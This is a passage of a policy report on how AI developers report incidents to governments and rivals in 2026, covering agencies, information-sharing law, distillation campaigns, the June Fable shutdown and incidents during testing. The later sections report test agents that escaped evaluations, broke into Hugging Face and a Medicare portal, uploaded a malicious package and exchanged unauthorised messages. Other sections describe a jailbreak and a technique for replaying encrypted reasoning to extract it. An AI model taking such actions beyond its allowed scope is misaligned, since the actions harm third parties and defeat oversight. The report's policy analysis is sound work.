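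CISA works with companies through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a voluntary partnership launched in 2021. In January 2025 it gave these partners a playbook for AI incidents, which covers how to share information about incidents and flaws in AI systems, what protects that information and what CISA does with it (CISA, 2025). Anthropic could have used this route in April 2026 to warn the makers of any software that the intruders had probed. CISA can pass such information to other agencies and to industry, within the limits that the sender marks on it. But it cannot order an AI company to keep its logs or close an account, because its binding directives apply only to federal civilian agencies.

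The agency is also short of staff. Nick Andersen, one of its senior officials, said it was working with its parent department to fill its depleted ranks, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It has little visible role in the White House's new AI task force, Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force*. A report published in August called on the government to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector with CISA as the lead agency. The designation would settle whom a developer should call first and, according to Johnson (2026) in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, would open up a range of federal services to AI companies.

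The FBI has powers that CISA lacks. Using a computer without permission can be a federal crime, so agents can interview suspects and, with a court's approval, search homes and seize servers. They can also require a communications provider to preserve existing records for 90 days while they seek a court order. In April, Anthropic could keep its own logs, but it could not make Discord keep the group's messages, as the FBI could.

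A developer that reports an incident to the FBI gives up some control over how it is handled. The FBI may share what it learns with other agencies, and a prosecution could make the details public. The FBI may also decide not to investigate if the case involves only a few hobbyists building websites.

### Agencies that can judge the danger

The National Security Agency set up its AI Security Center in 2023 to help protect American AI systems, especially those used for national security, from foreign threats. It can compare an intruder's network traces with foreign intelligence, a check that OpenAI's executives did not have in 2023. The agency was already using Mythos Preview in April 2026, so it could have tested whatever the intruders had asked the model to do. It has no authority to direct a private developer's response, and it might classify its findings, so the developer might never learn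 them.

CAISI, the testing centre in the US Commerce Department, could help establish how much a beginner could do with a particular model. It has no power to investigate an intruder, and warning hospitals or power companies is not its job, so it would have to pass an urgent report to CISA or the FBI. Freedom-of-information law gives some protection to trade secrets and confidential business information that CAISI holds.

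Britain makes a similar division. The AI Security Institute, part of the science ministry, tests models by agreement with their developers and is not a regulator. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advises victims of attacks and warns British organisations. It has agreed with the data protection regulator not to hand over a victim's information without first seeking the victim's consent, and freedom-of-information law does not cover GCHQ. The centre is therefore one of the safer places to report for a company worried about disclosure, although it cannot compel anyone to produce evidence.

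Many other countries have less established reporting arrangements. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information available up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### The Frontier Model Forum and the ISACs

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its member companies had signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and capability advances specific to frontier AI. The Forum does not appear to have published the agreement, so outsiders cannot tell whether members must report anything, how quickly, or what they may pass on to a government.

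A stranger using a member's restricted model would clearly fall under "threats". The Forum's membership also suits the April case, because it includes all three cloud companies that offered Mythos Preview. But the Forum has no investigators, and a software maker outside it would be warned only if a member passed the warning on.

An information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, reaches many more companies, usually in a single sector. Members commonly label each item they share to show who may see it, from named recipients only to anyone. If the logs had shown someone using Mythos Preview to study hospital software, Health-ISAC could have warned hospitals quickly, but it could not have forced anyone to patch the software.

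The US AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 proposed an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for AI. IT-ISAC, the information technology sector's centre, replied in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that the existing centres could do the job. In February 2026 Andersen, a CISA official, described the project as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and told reporters that he knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). There is no public sign that the AI centre had opened by late November 2026.

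A body called AI-ISAC already exists. It announced its launch in October 2025 in a press release, *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center*, which advertised a free webinar. It is apparently separate from the federal plan, since Andersen was still describing the government's version as unfinished four months later.

The government has opened a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle for software flaws that AI discovers. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, it checks incoming reports, removes duplicates and opens cases on CISA's existing disclosure platform. A developer could send it a flaw that an intruder had found using a stolen account, but would need to report the account theft elsewhere. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* advises companies considering taking part in such schemes to look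 at how the schemes will handle liability and confidentiality, which is still unsettled.

### Legal protection for companies that share

The main American protection for companies that share information is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, not to be confused with the agency CISA, which has the same initials. The Act limits a company's liability for sharing, shields exchanges between rivals from antitrust claims, keeps the shared material out of freedom-of-information releases and restricts how regulators can use it, according to Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses*. Sharing also does not waive legal privilege, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*.

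These protections apply to "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", which are roughly the details that identify an attack and the means of stopping it. In the April case, the protections would probably have covered the intruders' network addresses, their method of locating the model and the flaw that gave contractors an API key. An account of a vendor's poor vetting of its staff fits the definitions less well. The Act also protects only the sharing, so if the break-in had harmed a partner, that partner could still have sued over the break-in.

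A company that reports to the federal government generally keeps the liability protection only if it uses the Department of Homeland Security's channel. If it emails the FBI instead, it loses that protection but keeps most of the others. The Act also directs Homeland Security to relay reports received through its automated channel to several other departments, including Defense. Anthropic was suing the Department of Defense in April 2026, so it would have had to assume that the Department of Defense would receive any report it sent through that channel.

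The Act's original term ended on 30 September 2025, and Congress has let it lapse twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The first extension ran to 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the second to 30 September. In September a stopgap funding bill extended the Act to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

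The Act was therefore in force during the April access and still in force in late November, with less than three weeks left. The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035, and 35 business associations have asked Congress to keep that provision. But the Senate had not begun debating its own version of the bill by early November, after a July vote to start debate failed 50 to 46, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. A developer that found an intruder on 12 December might first have to check whether the Act was still in force.

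Companies have also lost some legal protection when they meet officials in groups. The Department of Homeland Security replaced an older council where infrastructure companies met officials with one called ANCHOR-CI. The new charter omits the liability protections that let executives speak openly, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

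### How AI companies share information about distillation

The best-documented exchange of warnings between AI companies concerns distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Outsiders who do this on a large scale normally use the same paid interface as any customer, often through accounts with false details. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee that three US companies treated the practice as a breach of their terms of service. She classed it as one of several forms of misuse.

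OpenAI and Anthropic went to Congress and the public early. In February 2026, OpenAI sent a House committee a memo accusing the Chinese company DeepSeek. Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax.

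In April, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect such attempts. According to the version in Hindustan Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, OpenAI confirmed that it took part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. The Slop News rewrote the story as *AI rivals unite against Chinese model theft* and added that the companies were unsure how much antitrust guidance allowed them to share.

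Their doubt is understandable, even with the 2015 Act in force. The Act protects sharing information about cybersecurity threats, but its definition of a threat excludes conduct that only breaches a consumer's terms of service. A company running thousands of false accounts is not an ordinary consumer, though a cautious lawyer might still hesitate to rely on the Act.

A campaign against OpenAI in July looked more like a conventional attack. OpenAI hides the intermediate steps its models write while working through a task, because they are valuable training data. It sends them to the customer's software as an encrypted block, which the software returns with the next request. The campaign's operators copied a block from one conversation into another and asked the model there to write it out in plain text.

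OpenAI first saw the activity on 1 July, at low volume. On 24 and 25 July it counted 16,000 requests from 4,000 users. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when the company "fully disrupted" the operation. OpenAI attributed a core part of the campaign to people working for Moonshot but published no technical evidence. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, dated 30 September, OpenAI stressed that nobody had broken its encryption or entered a database.

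OpenAI shared its findings with the Forum and through government information-sharing channels, and it worked with outside providers to disrupt accounts that came through their services, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. The response was coordinated, but its speed is unknown. The public post came 64 days after the campaign ended, and a rival warned in July would have been much better off than one that found out in late September.

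Anthropic had encountered the same trick. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), it accused Moonshot of replaying saved reasoning in new sessions to recover the full text, as Tom's Hardware describes. One company may have warned the other through the Forum. But independent researchers had also tested the weakness on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in early July and reported it to the companies, after which their attack stopped working. It is therefore hard to tell how much, if at all, the Forum contributed to the fix.

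The Anthropic report named seven Chinese companies. It attributed the largest campaign to Alibaba, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July and a peak of nearly 3 million in a day, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026). Moonshot's campaign involved over 23 million exchanges. For ten days, Moonshot passed its own customers' questions to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts and presented the answers as its own. Zhipu first targeted the cyberattack abilities of Claude Fable, then moved to an older model when Anthropic tightened its safeguards. Distillation can be a slow way of copying the abilities that lead a developer to restrict a model.

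The US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA also issued a public joint advisory that named six Chinese companies, unwire.hk reports. Five of the six also appear in Anthropic's report, but StepFun does not, so the agencies presumably had information about StepFun from another company or from their own work.

Anthropic wrote that it had shared intelligence from its cases with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", the kind of discretionary wording that Stelling and colleagues criticised in safety frameworks.

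### OpenAI's account of November 2026

On 20 November OpenAI said that it acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week for distillation, and that the pace rose markedly over the summer. When it confirms a breach, it acts against the whole network of accounts and shares indicators with other model providers, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. No public figures seem to show how many indicators the companies exchange or how many accounts they have closed because of a competitor's warning.

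OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover a model's reasoning from an earlier request. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, which ties each block of reasoning to the conversation that produced it.

OpenAI also trained two copies of a smaller model on a stronger model's programming and defensive cybersecurity work. One copy saw the stronger model's exact reasoning, and the other saw only the summaries shown to ordinary users. The copy that saw the exact reasoning usually did better after initial training, but after further training it stayed ahead only with the largest amount of computing power tested, according to OKDIARIO. Hiding the reasoning may therefore help somewhat, but someone copying a model can still learn a good deal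 from its ordinary answers.

### Would the same channel carry news of a break-in?

A company that can tell its rivals which accounts and network addresses a distiller used can share much of the same type of information about an intruder. The Forum's channel was already running in April 2026, but nothing published shows whether Anthropic used it to report the access to Mythos Preview.

The incentives for reporting distillation are different, however. The company is reporting something a foreign competitor did to it, usually after banning the accounts involved. The other members face the same campaigns, so it can expect useful warnings in return. US officials also estimate that distillation costs American AI companies billions of dollars a year, which gives them a shared commercial reason to stop it.

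News of a break-in through a contractor reflects badly on the company that hired the contractor, and the other members, which sell competing models, might use it against that company. Altman publicly mocked the promotion of Mythos Preview in the same month that the Discord group was using it. A member might reasonably worry about giving OpenAI proof that such a group had access to its own restricted model.

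OpenAI told the Forum about a weakness in its own product, so companies will sometimes admit a failing to competitors. But OpenAI had much less to lose than Anthropic would have had in April, because outside researchers had already found related flaws and were writing about them, and OpenAI knew that its rivals' models had the same problem.

Omitting the sender's name from a report would not help much, because everyone would know that Mythos Preview was Anthropic's model. A report could instead omit the model. A message such as "An intruder has used accounts at this vendor, check yours" would have given a rival most of the information it needed, with less harm to Anthropic, but it would not have shown a government how dangerous the access was. The Forum therefore looks like a plausible way to warn other developers after a break-in but a poor substitute for a report to an agency.

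The table compares what each body could do with a voluntary report of unauthorised access.

| Body | Warn likely targets | Obtain evidence by legal force | Judge what the model could do | Pass the report on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA and its collaborative | Yes, across sectors | No | Only with access to the model or outside help | To agencies and partners, within the sender's markings |
| FBI | Yes | Yes, usually with a court's approval | With outside help | To other agencies, and possibly into open court |
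| NSA AI Security Center | Yes, mainly government and defence contractors | Only under foreign-intelligence law | Yes, for models the agency can use | Within government, though it may classify its findings |
| CAISI | Not its role | No | Yes, if the developer agrees | To other agencies, with some protection for business secrets |
| UK AI Security Institute | Not its role | No | Yes, if the developer agrees | Within government, with some protection for business secrets |
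| UK National Cyber Security Centre | Yes, in Britain | No | With outside help | To the data protection regulator only after seeking consent |
| Frontier Model Forum | Its members only | No | Through its members' experts | On unpublished terms |
| Sector ISACs | Their members | No | Rarely | As far as the sender's label allows |
| Federal AI-ISAC | Not known to be operating | – | – | – |

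## The June 2026 order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government learned of a weakness in an Anthropic model from Amazon's chief executive, who mentioned it on a phone call about something else. A day later the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Nobody had broken into the company or stolen an account, but the case may affect how willing other developers are to report problems with their models, because they could see how officials might react.

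### The executive order of 2 June

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The White House had postponed a ceremony planned for 21 May over concerns that the order would harm American competitiveness, and the final version cut the government's time to review a new model from 90 days to 30, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

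The text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies until 1 August to set up classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers by the same date. Under the framework, a developer could give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners with officials. Trump added that this part of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as broadly continuing the federal reliance on voluntary testing.

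The framework covers the period before release. The order requires safeguards against insiders while the government holds a model, but it doesn't give developers a way to report an intruder or a weakness they discover later. Agencies still had seven weeks to finish the framework when the Commerce Department acted.

### From Amazon's researchers to the Treasury Secretary

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with safeguards meant to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. On the same day it gave a few Glasswing partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, or a way around some of Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic.

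On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, brought up the finding on his call with White House officials. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day and said he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies.

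This account comes from two people familiar with Amazon, who had some reason to make the approach look accidental. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes a more deliberate approach, in which Amazon called officials that night to share its researchers' report. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon has declined to discuss the details.

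No published account reports that Anthropic told the government about the bypass before Amazon did. Fable had been out for only two days, Anthropic considered the finding minor, and no federal rule required a report.

### The directive of 12 June

The administration and Anthropic disagree about how much warning the company received. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 pm Eastern time, cited a "national security threat" without explaining it, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

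Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm. He required the company to get a licence before providing Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign country or any "foreign person" anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. US export law can treat giving technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so the rule applied to Anthropic's foreign staff.

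Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that it would disable both models for all customers. Both were offline by about 10 pm. The worldwide shutdown was Anthropic's choice, but the company had few other ways to comply that evening.

The Commerce Department had never used this power, which comes from a 2018 law on exports of emerging technologies, according to an expert cited in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Other experts doubted that the power applied. Anthropic's customers use the models remotely, and export regulations do not control remote access. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

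Lutnick imposed a licence requirement by letter ten days after Trump wrote that his order did not authorise one. The two documents do not strictly conflict, because Trump's exclusion covers only one section of his order and Lutnick relied on a different law. But a developer that read the order on 2 June would have had little reason to expect the letter.

### The administration's case

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Officials had new reasons to worry about what Mythos could do. On 11 June, the day of Jassy's call, Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the National Security Agency, told a hearing that the model had broken into nearly all of the government's classified systems within hours. A US official later told the Associated Press that an Anthropic model had found vulnerabilities in classified systems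 (Winnipeg Free Press, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). A fast shutdown would have been easy to defend if the bypass had given the public those abilities through Fable.

Officials also blamed Anthropic's reaction. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the government's request and that the administration had imposed the controls reluctantly (Fortune, 2026). A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" that had damaged the government's trust, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

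An earlier disagreement over who could use Mythos had weakened that trust. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecommunications company's access when the government asked. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

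### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic called the finding narrow and the shutdown unwarranted. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop new releases, because no developer can make a model impossible to jailbreak. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. It said officials had so far given it only verbal evidence.

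In the Amazon report, Fable had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later published tests in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) showing that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models.

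These results come from the company with the most to gain from them, but another developer could repeat the comparison. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and received the Amazon report from Anthropic, also told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents. The tests are a strong argument against treating this bypass as an emergency. They do not address the separate worry that a foreign intelligence service might get hold of Mythos 5 itself, which had fewer safeguards to bypass.

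### What the security experts said defenders lost

On 14 June a group of security specialists, including executives from Adobe and Nvidia, asked the administration to lift the controls. More than 100 people had signed the request by 23 June. They wrote that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that taking away the best defensive tools without a good reason was dangerous. Programmers relied on the models to prepare for attacks by rival AI systems. The signatories said Chinese models were only months behind American ones and suggested that the Chinese government might secretly have more capable systems, according to The Daily Upside's *Anthropic Fights to Bring Most Powerful AI Models Back Online*.

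The letter gives a good reason to doubt that the shutdown helped, but a weaker one to think that it left defenders badly exposed. If other models can do much the same work, the controls did little to stop attackers, but defenders could also switch to those models. Many signatories said they already used several, and Anthropic's other models stayed online. The loss was probably greatest for the partners using Mythos 5 on difficult flaws that weaker models miss.

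### How access came back

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited set of US organisations. Lutnick said he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" (Zimmermann, 2026, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*). Fable stayed offline while talks continued (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *US Authorizes Limited Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day.

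Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic also promised to quickly investigate any "significant jailbreaks or misuse patterns" it identifies and to notify "appropriate government counterparts". According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Lutnick wrote in his letter lifting the controls that the company had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity.

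These promises probably would not have covered the Discord group in April. Its members got in through a contractor's access, so they did not need a jailbreak, and they reportedly built websites, which few people would call malicious. Anthropic might have counted two weeks of use by strangers as a "misuse pattern", but that would have been its own decision. Its public promise also doesn't include a deadline or specify an agency.

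### The unfinished severity scale

On 18 June Politico reported that Anthropic and the government were negotiating a deal that included a joint framework for judging how dangerous a jailbreak is. Anthropic later said it had worked on its draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, with feedback from the government.

The draft published by Anthropic grades a jailbreak from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the last. Assessors score four things:

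- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find the technique

They add up the scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. If the first score is zero, they stop and the jailbreak gets a 0 overall. For example, a jailbreak that let a model find the software flaw Log4Shell would have been serious in December 2021, when, the draft assumes, no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

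If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon finding would probably score 0 as well. That score may be correct, but it means a company in a dispute with the government has drafted a scale on which it would win. Officials who believed the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities would presumably have contested the first score. A shared scale would at least have narrowed the argument to a question both sides could test.

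Anthropic and its partners do not appear to have finished the framework. In late November Anthropic still called it an early draft on its page, and there is no public sign that the government has adopted it. Even a finished version would not grade unauthorised access, since someone using a restricted model through a stolen account may have no safeguards to bypass.

The wider framework that Trump ordered is also hard to assess. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic submitted edits to a draft in late July, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026). The White House reportedly met the 1 August deadline, but by early August it had not disclosed what the framework contained or when companies would start using it, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

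### The senators' letter of 3 August

Five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly, wrote to six senior officials on 3 August, calling the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" (U.S. Senate, 2026). They contrasted the shutdown in June with the response in July, when OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's network. They wrote that the government "cannot be passive" as such abilities emerge. CyberScoop's *Dem senators criticize Trump administration decisionmaking on AI security risks* summarised their complaint as the administration being too passive in one case and overstepping in the other.

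The difference in treatment is striking because the OpenAI models broke into a real company, while nobody has shown that the Fable bypass harmed anyone. But the cases differ in ways that the senators did not discuss. Fable was on sale to the public, so the government could reduce the danger by limiting access. OpenAI's models escaped during an internal evaluation, which export controls on customers would not have prevented. The senators also belong to the opposition party, but the difference in treatment is still real.

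They also argued that sudden restrictions push customers towards Chinese models, and noted that one Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after the shutdown. The rise suggests that investors expected some customers to switch, but it doesn't show that any did.

The senators asked for answers to nine questions within 30 days. They wanted to know how officials decide that a model is dangerous, which laws they use, how they distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable risk, and how a company can appeal. The senators did not ask how the government should learn of a weakness or whether a developer must report one.

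### Does the fear of a shutdown delay reports?

Suppose Anthropic had discovered the Discord group after the June shutdown instead of before it. On the first day, it could have told officials little more than that strangers had been using a restricted model for two weeks. That alone might have led an official to order the model offline. If the company had waited a few days to read its logs, it could have reported that the group had built websites. But if the logs had revealed preparations for an attack, the makers of the targeted software would have lost those days to respond. The company could also have mentioned only Mythos Preview and left out the other unreleased models.

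The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if doing so can lead to enforcement. It recommends that the thresholds for reviewing a model not depend on information that companies volunteer. Companies do have an incentive to withhold information, but there is little evidence so far that it has changed their behaviour.

Anthropic's statement of 12 June may be an example of narrow disclosure. The company had already reviewed the report it believed was behind the directive. It wrote that the technique had identified a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, but did not mention the code that exploited one of them. However, this was a public statement written within hours, and Anthropic disclosed the code on 30 June.

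The June shutdown evidently did not deter OpenAI, however, from admitting its role in the Hugging Face break-in. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July, according to Tech Policy Press (2026). OpenAI also admitted that it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the test. But this is weak evidence that companies will still disclose incidents voluntarily, because the victim had already gone public and investigators might well have traced the attack to OpenAI. A company has a much better chance of keeping an intrusion secret when it happens in the company's own systems and no one else has noticed it.

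Fear may also make companies consult the government more before a release. OpenAI limited public access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June after discussions with the administration, and a person familiar with the June order told Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House". But a developer that cooperates closely on a planned launch may still hesitate to report an embarrassing break-in.

### Did the informal tip cause an overreaction?

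The speed of the June order suggests that it did. Lutnick's letter arrived about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent. No published account mentions the government testing whether other models could do the same thing, although Anthropic said it had checked this by the time it announced the shutdown. An official who ignores a warning from the head of Amazon will also take much of the blame if an attack follows, while Anthropic and its customers bear most of the harm from a needless shutdown.

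Jassy's call was one of several influences on officials. According to Axios, they also had Amazon's written report and had heard from at least five other companies. The National Security Agency already wanted export controls, the administration distrusted Anthropic over its list of partners, and the Pentagon was fighting the company in court. The call may have prompted a step that some officials already favoured. If so, a formal channel would have helped less than the speed of the order suggests.

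It could still have given the report to CAISI, which already had a testing agreement with Anthropic. CAISI could then have tried the same tasks on a few other models before Lutnick sent his letter. If the results had matched Anthropic's, officials could still have restricted Mythos 5 over fears about foreign intelligence services, but they would have found it much harder to justify an emergency order against Fable.

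## The 2026 testing incidents and the White House demand for disclosure

During 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had entered other organisations' systems. This is the reverse of an outsider gaining unauthorised access to a restricted model, but here too the developer held most of the evidence and largely chose whom to tell. The companies released more dates for these incidents than Anthropic did for the April access to Mythos Preview, so these cases provide the best record of how quickly developers notify others when little compels them to. In October such incidents led the White House to demand immediate disclosure from AI companies.

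### Three cases and their dates

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with software tools, without a person approving each step. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Nearly 700 agents took part, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. According to its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It said so publicly the next day.

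Another OpenAI agent had already got into a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, on 18 June. It also reached three other systems. Services Australia, a government agency, runs Medicare. OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays a report in The Guardian, instead dates the notice to mid-September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the privacy consequences minor and said the agent did not appear to have obtained citizens' personal data.

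Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had compromised systems at three organisations, the first in April. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* describes each case. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real website that had the same name as a test's fictional target. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems ran it during the hour or so it was available. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application.

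| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI and the Medicare portal | Anthropic's evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 11–13 July | 18 June | April (earliest incident) |
| Developer detects it | 20 July | August | Between 23 July, when its review began, and 30 July |
| Notice to the affected party or government | By 21 July | 10 September | By 30 July |
| Public disclosure | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Date unclear | 30 July |
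| Event to detection | 7 to 9 days | 44 to 74 days | 84 to 120 days |
| Detection to notice | At most 1 day | 10 to 40 days | At most 7 days |

Detection took longer than notification in all three cases. The difference is largest for Anthropic, which needed at least twelve weeks to find the earliest incident and at most one week to tell the people affected. The Medicare case is closer. If OpenAI found out on 1 August and told the government on 15 September rather than the 10th, the two delays were almost equal, at 44 and 45 days.

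A rule requiring a report within 72 hours of discovery would therefore have made a real difference in Australia. OpenAI would have had to tell the government by 3 September at the latest, and possibly by 4 August, which is one to five weeks earlier than it did. OpenAI may have wanted to establish what the agent had done first, but it could have told Services Australia that it was still investigating, and the agency could have begun searching its own logs. In Anthropic's case, the same rule would have cut at most four days from a total of at least 91.

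These figures probably make the companies' record look better than it is, because the table leaves out any incident that a developer kept to itself or that nobody has found yet.

### How the companies found out

Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. It checked more than 141,000 evaluation runs and published its findings within a week. Evidence of the April incident had apparently been in its records for about three months, and the company found it quickly once it had a reason to look.

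OpenAI's disclosure is the clearest example in the 2026 record of one developer's disclosure helping another. The news that test agents could reach a real company was enough for Anthropic to start a search, so OpenAI did not have to send it any technical details. A warning about the April access to Mythos Preview might have prompted similar searches.

The victims were a much less dependable source of warnings. Hugging Face noticed its intruders, but the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed theirs. *GovAI's Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers and government evaluators as well as from the companies involved. Britain's AI Security Institute, for instance, revealed on 4 August that agents using Mythos 5 had targeted real people during one of its tests. A Reuters report, carried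 by CNA as *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, found that developers often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them.

OpenAI could also have learned of its problem about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. By its own account, an internal team saw its models communicating without authorisation in late May, but nobody escalated the observation. A rule that starts the reporting clock at "discovery" would need to specify whose discovery counts. If any employee's observation is enough, the company may miss the deadline before its security chief has heard anything, but counting only what senior managers know would let staff delay the clock by not telling them.

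If OpenAI had been required to report near misses, a government might have learned of the May observation before the attack. But an official who read in May that test agents had been exchanging messages might not have seen a reason to act.

### Representative Casar's questions about escalation

In a letter dated 10 August, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and 21 other members of the House of Representatives asked Anthropic when it had learned of each incident and when it had first contacted the affected companies (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Outsiders could use those two dates to tell slow detection from slow notification.

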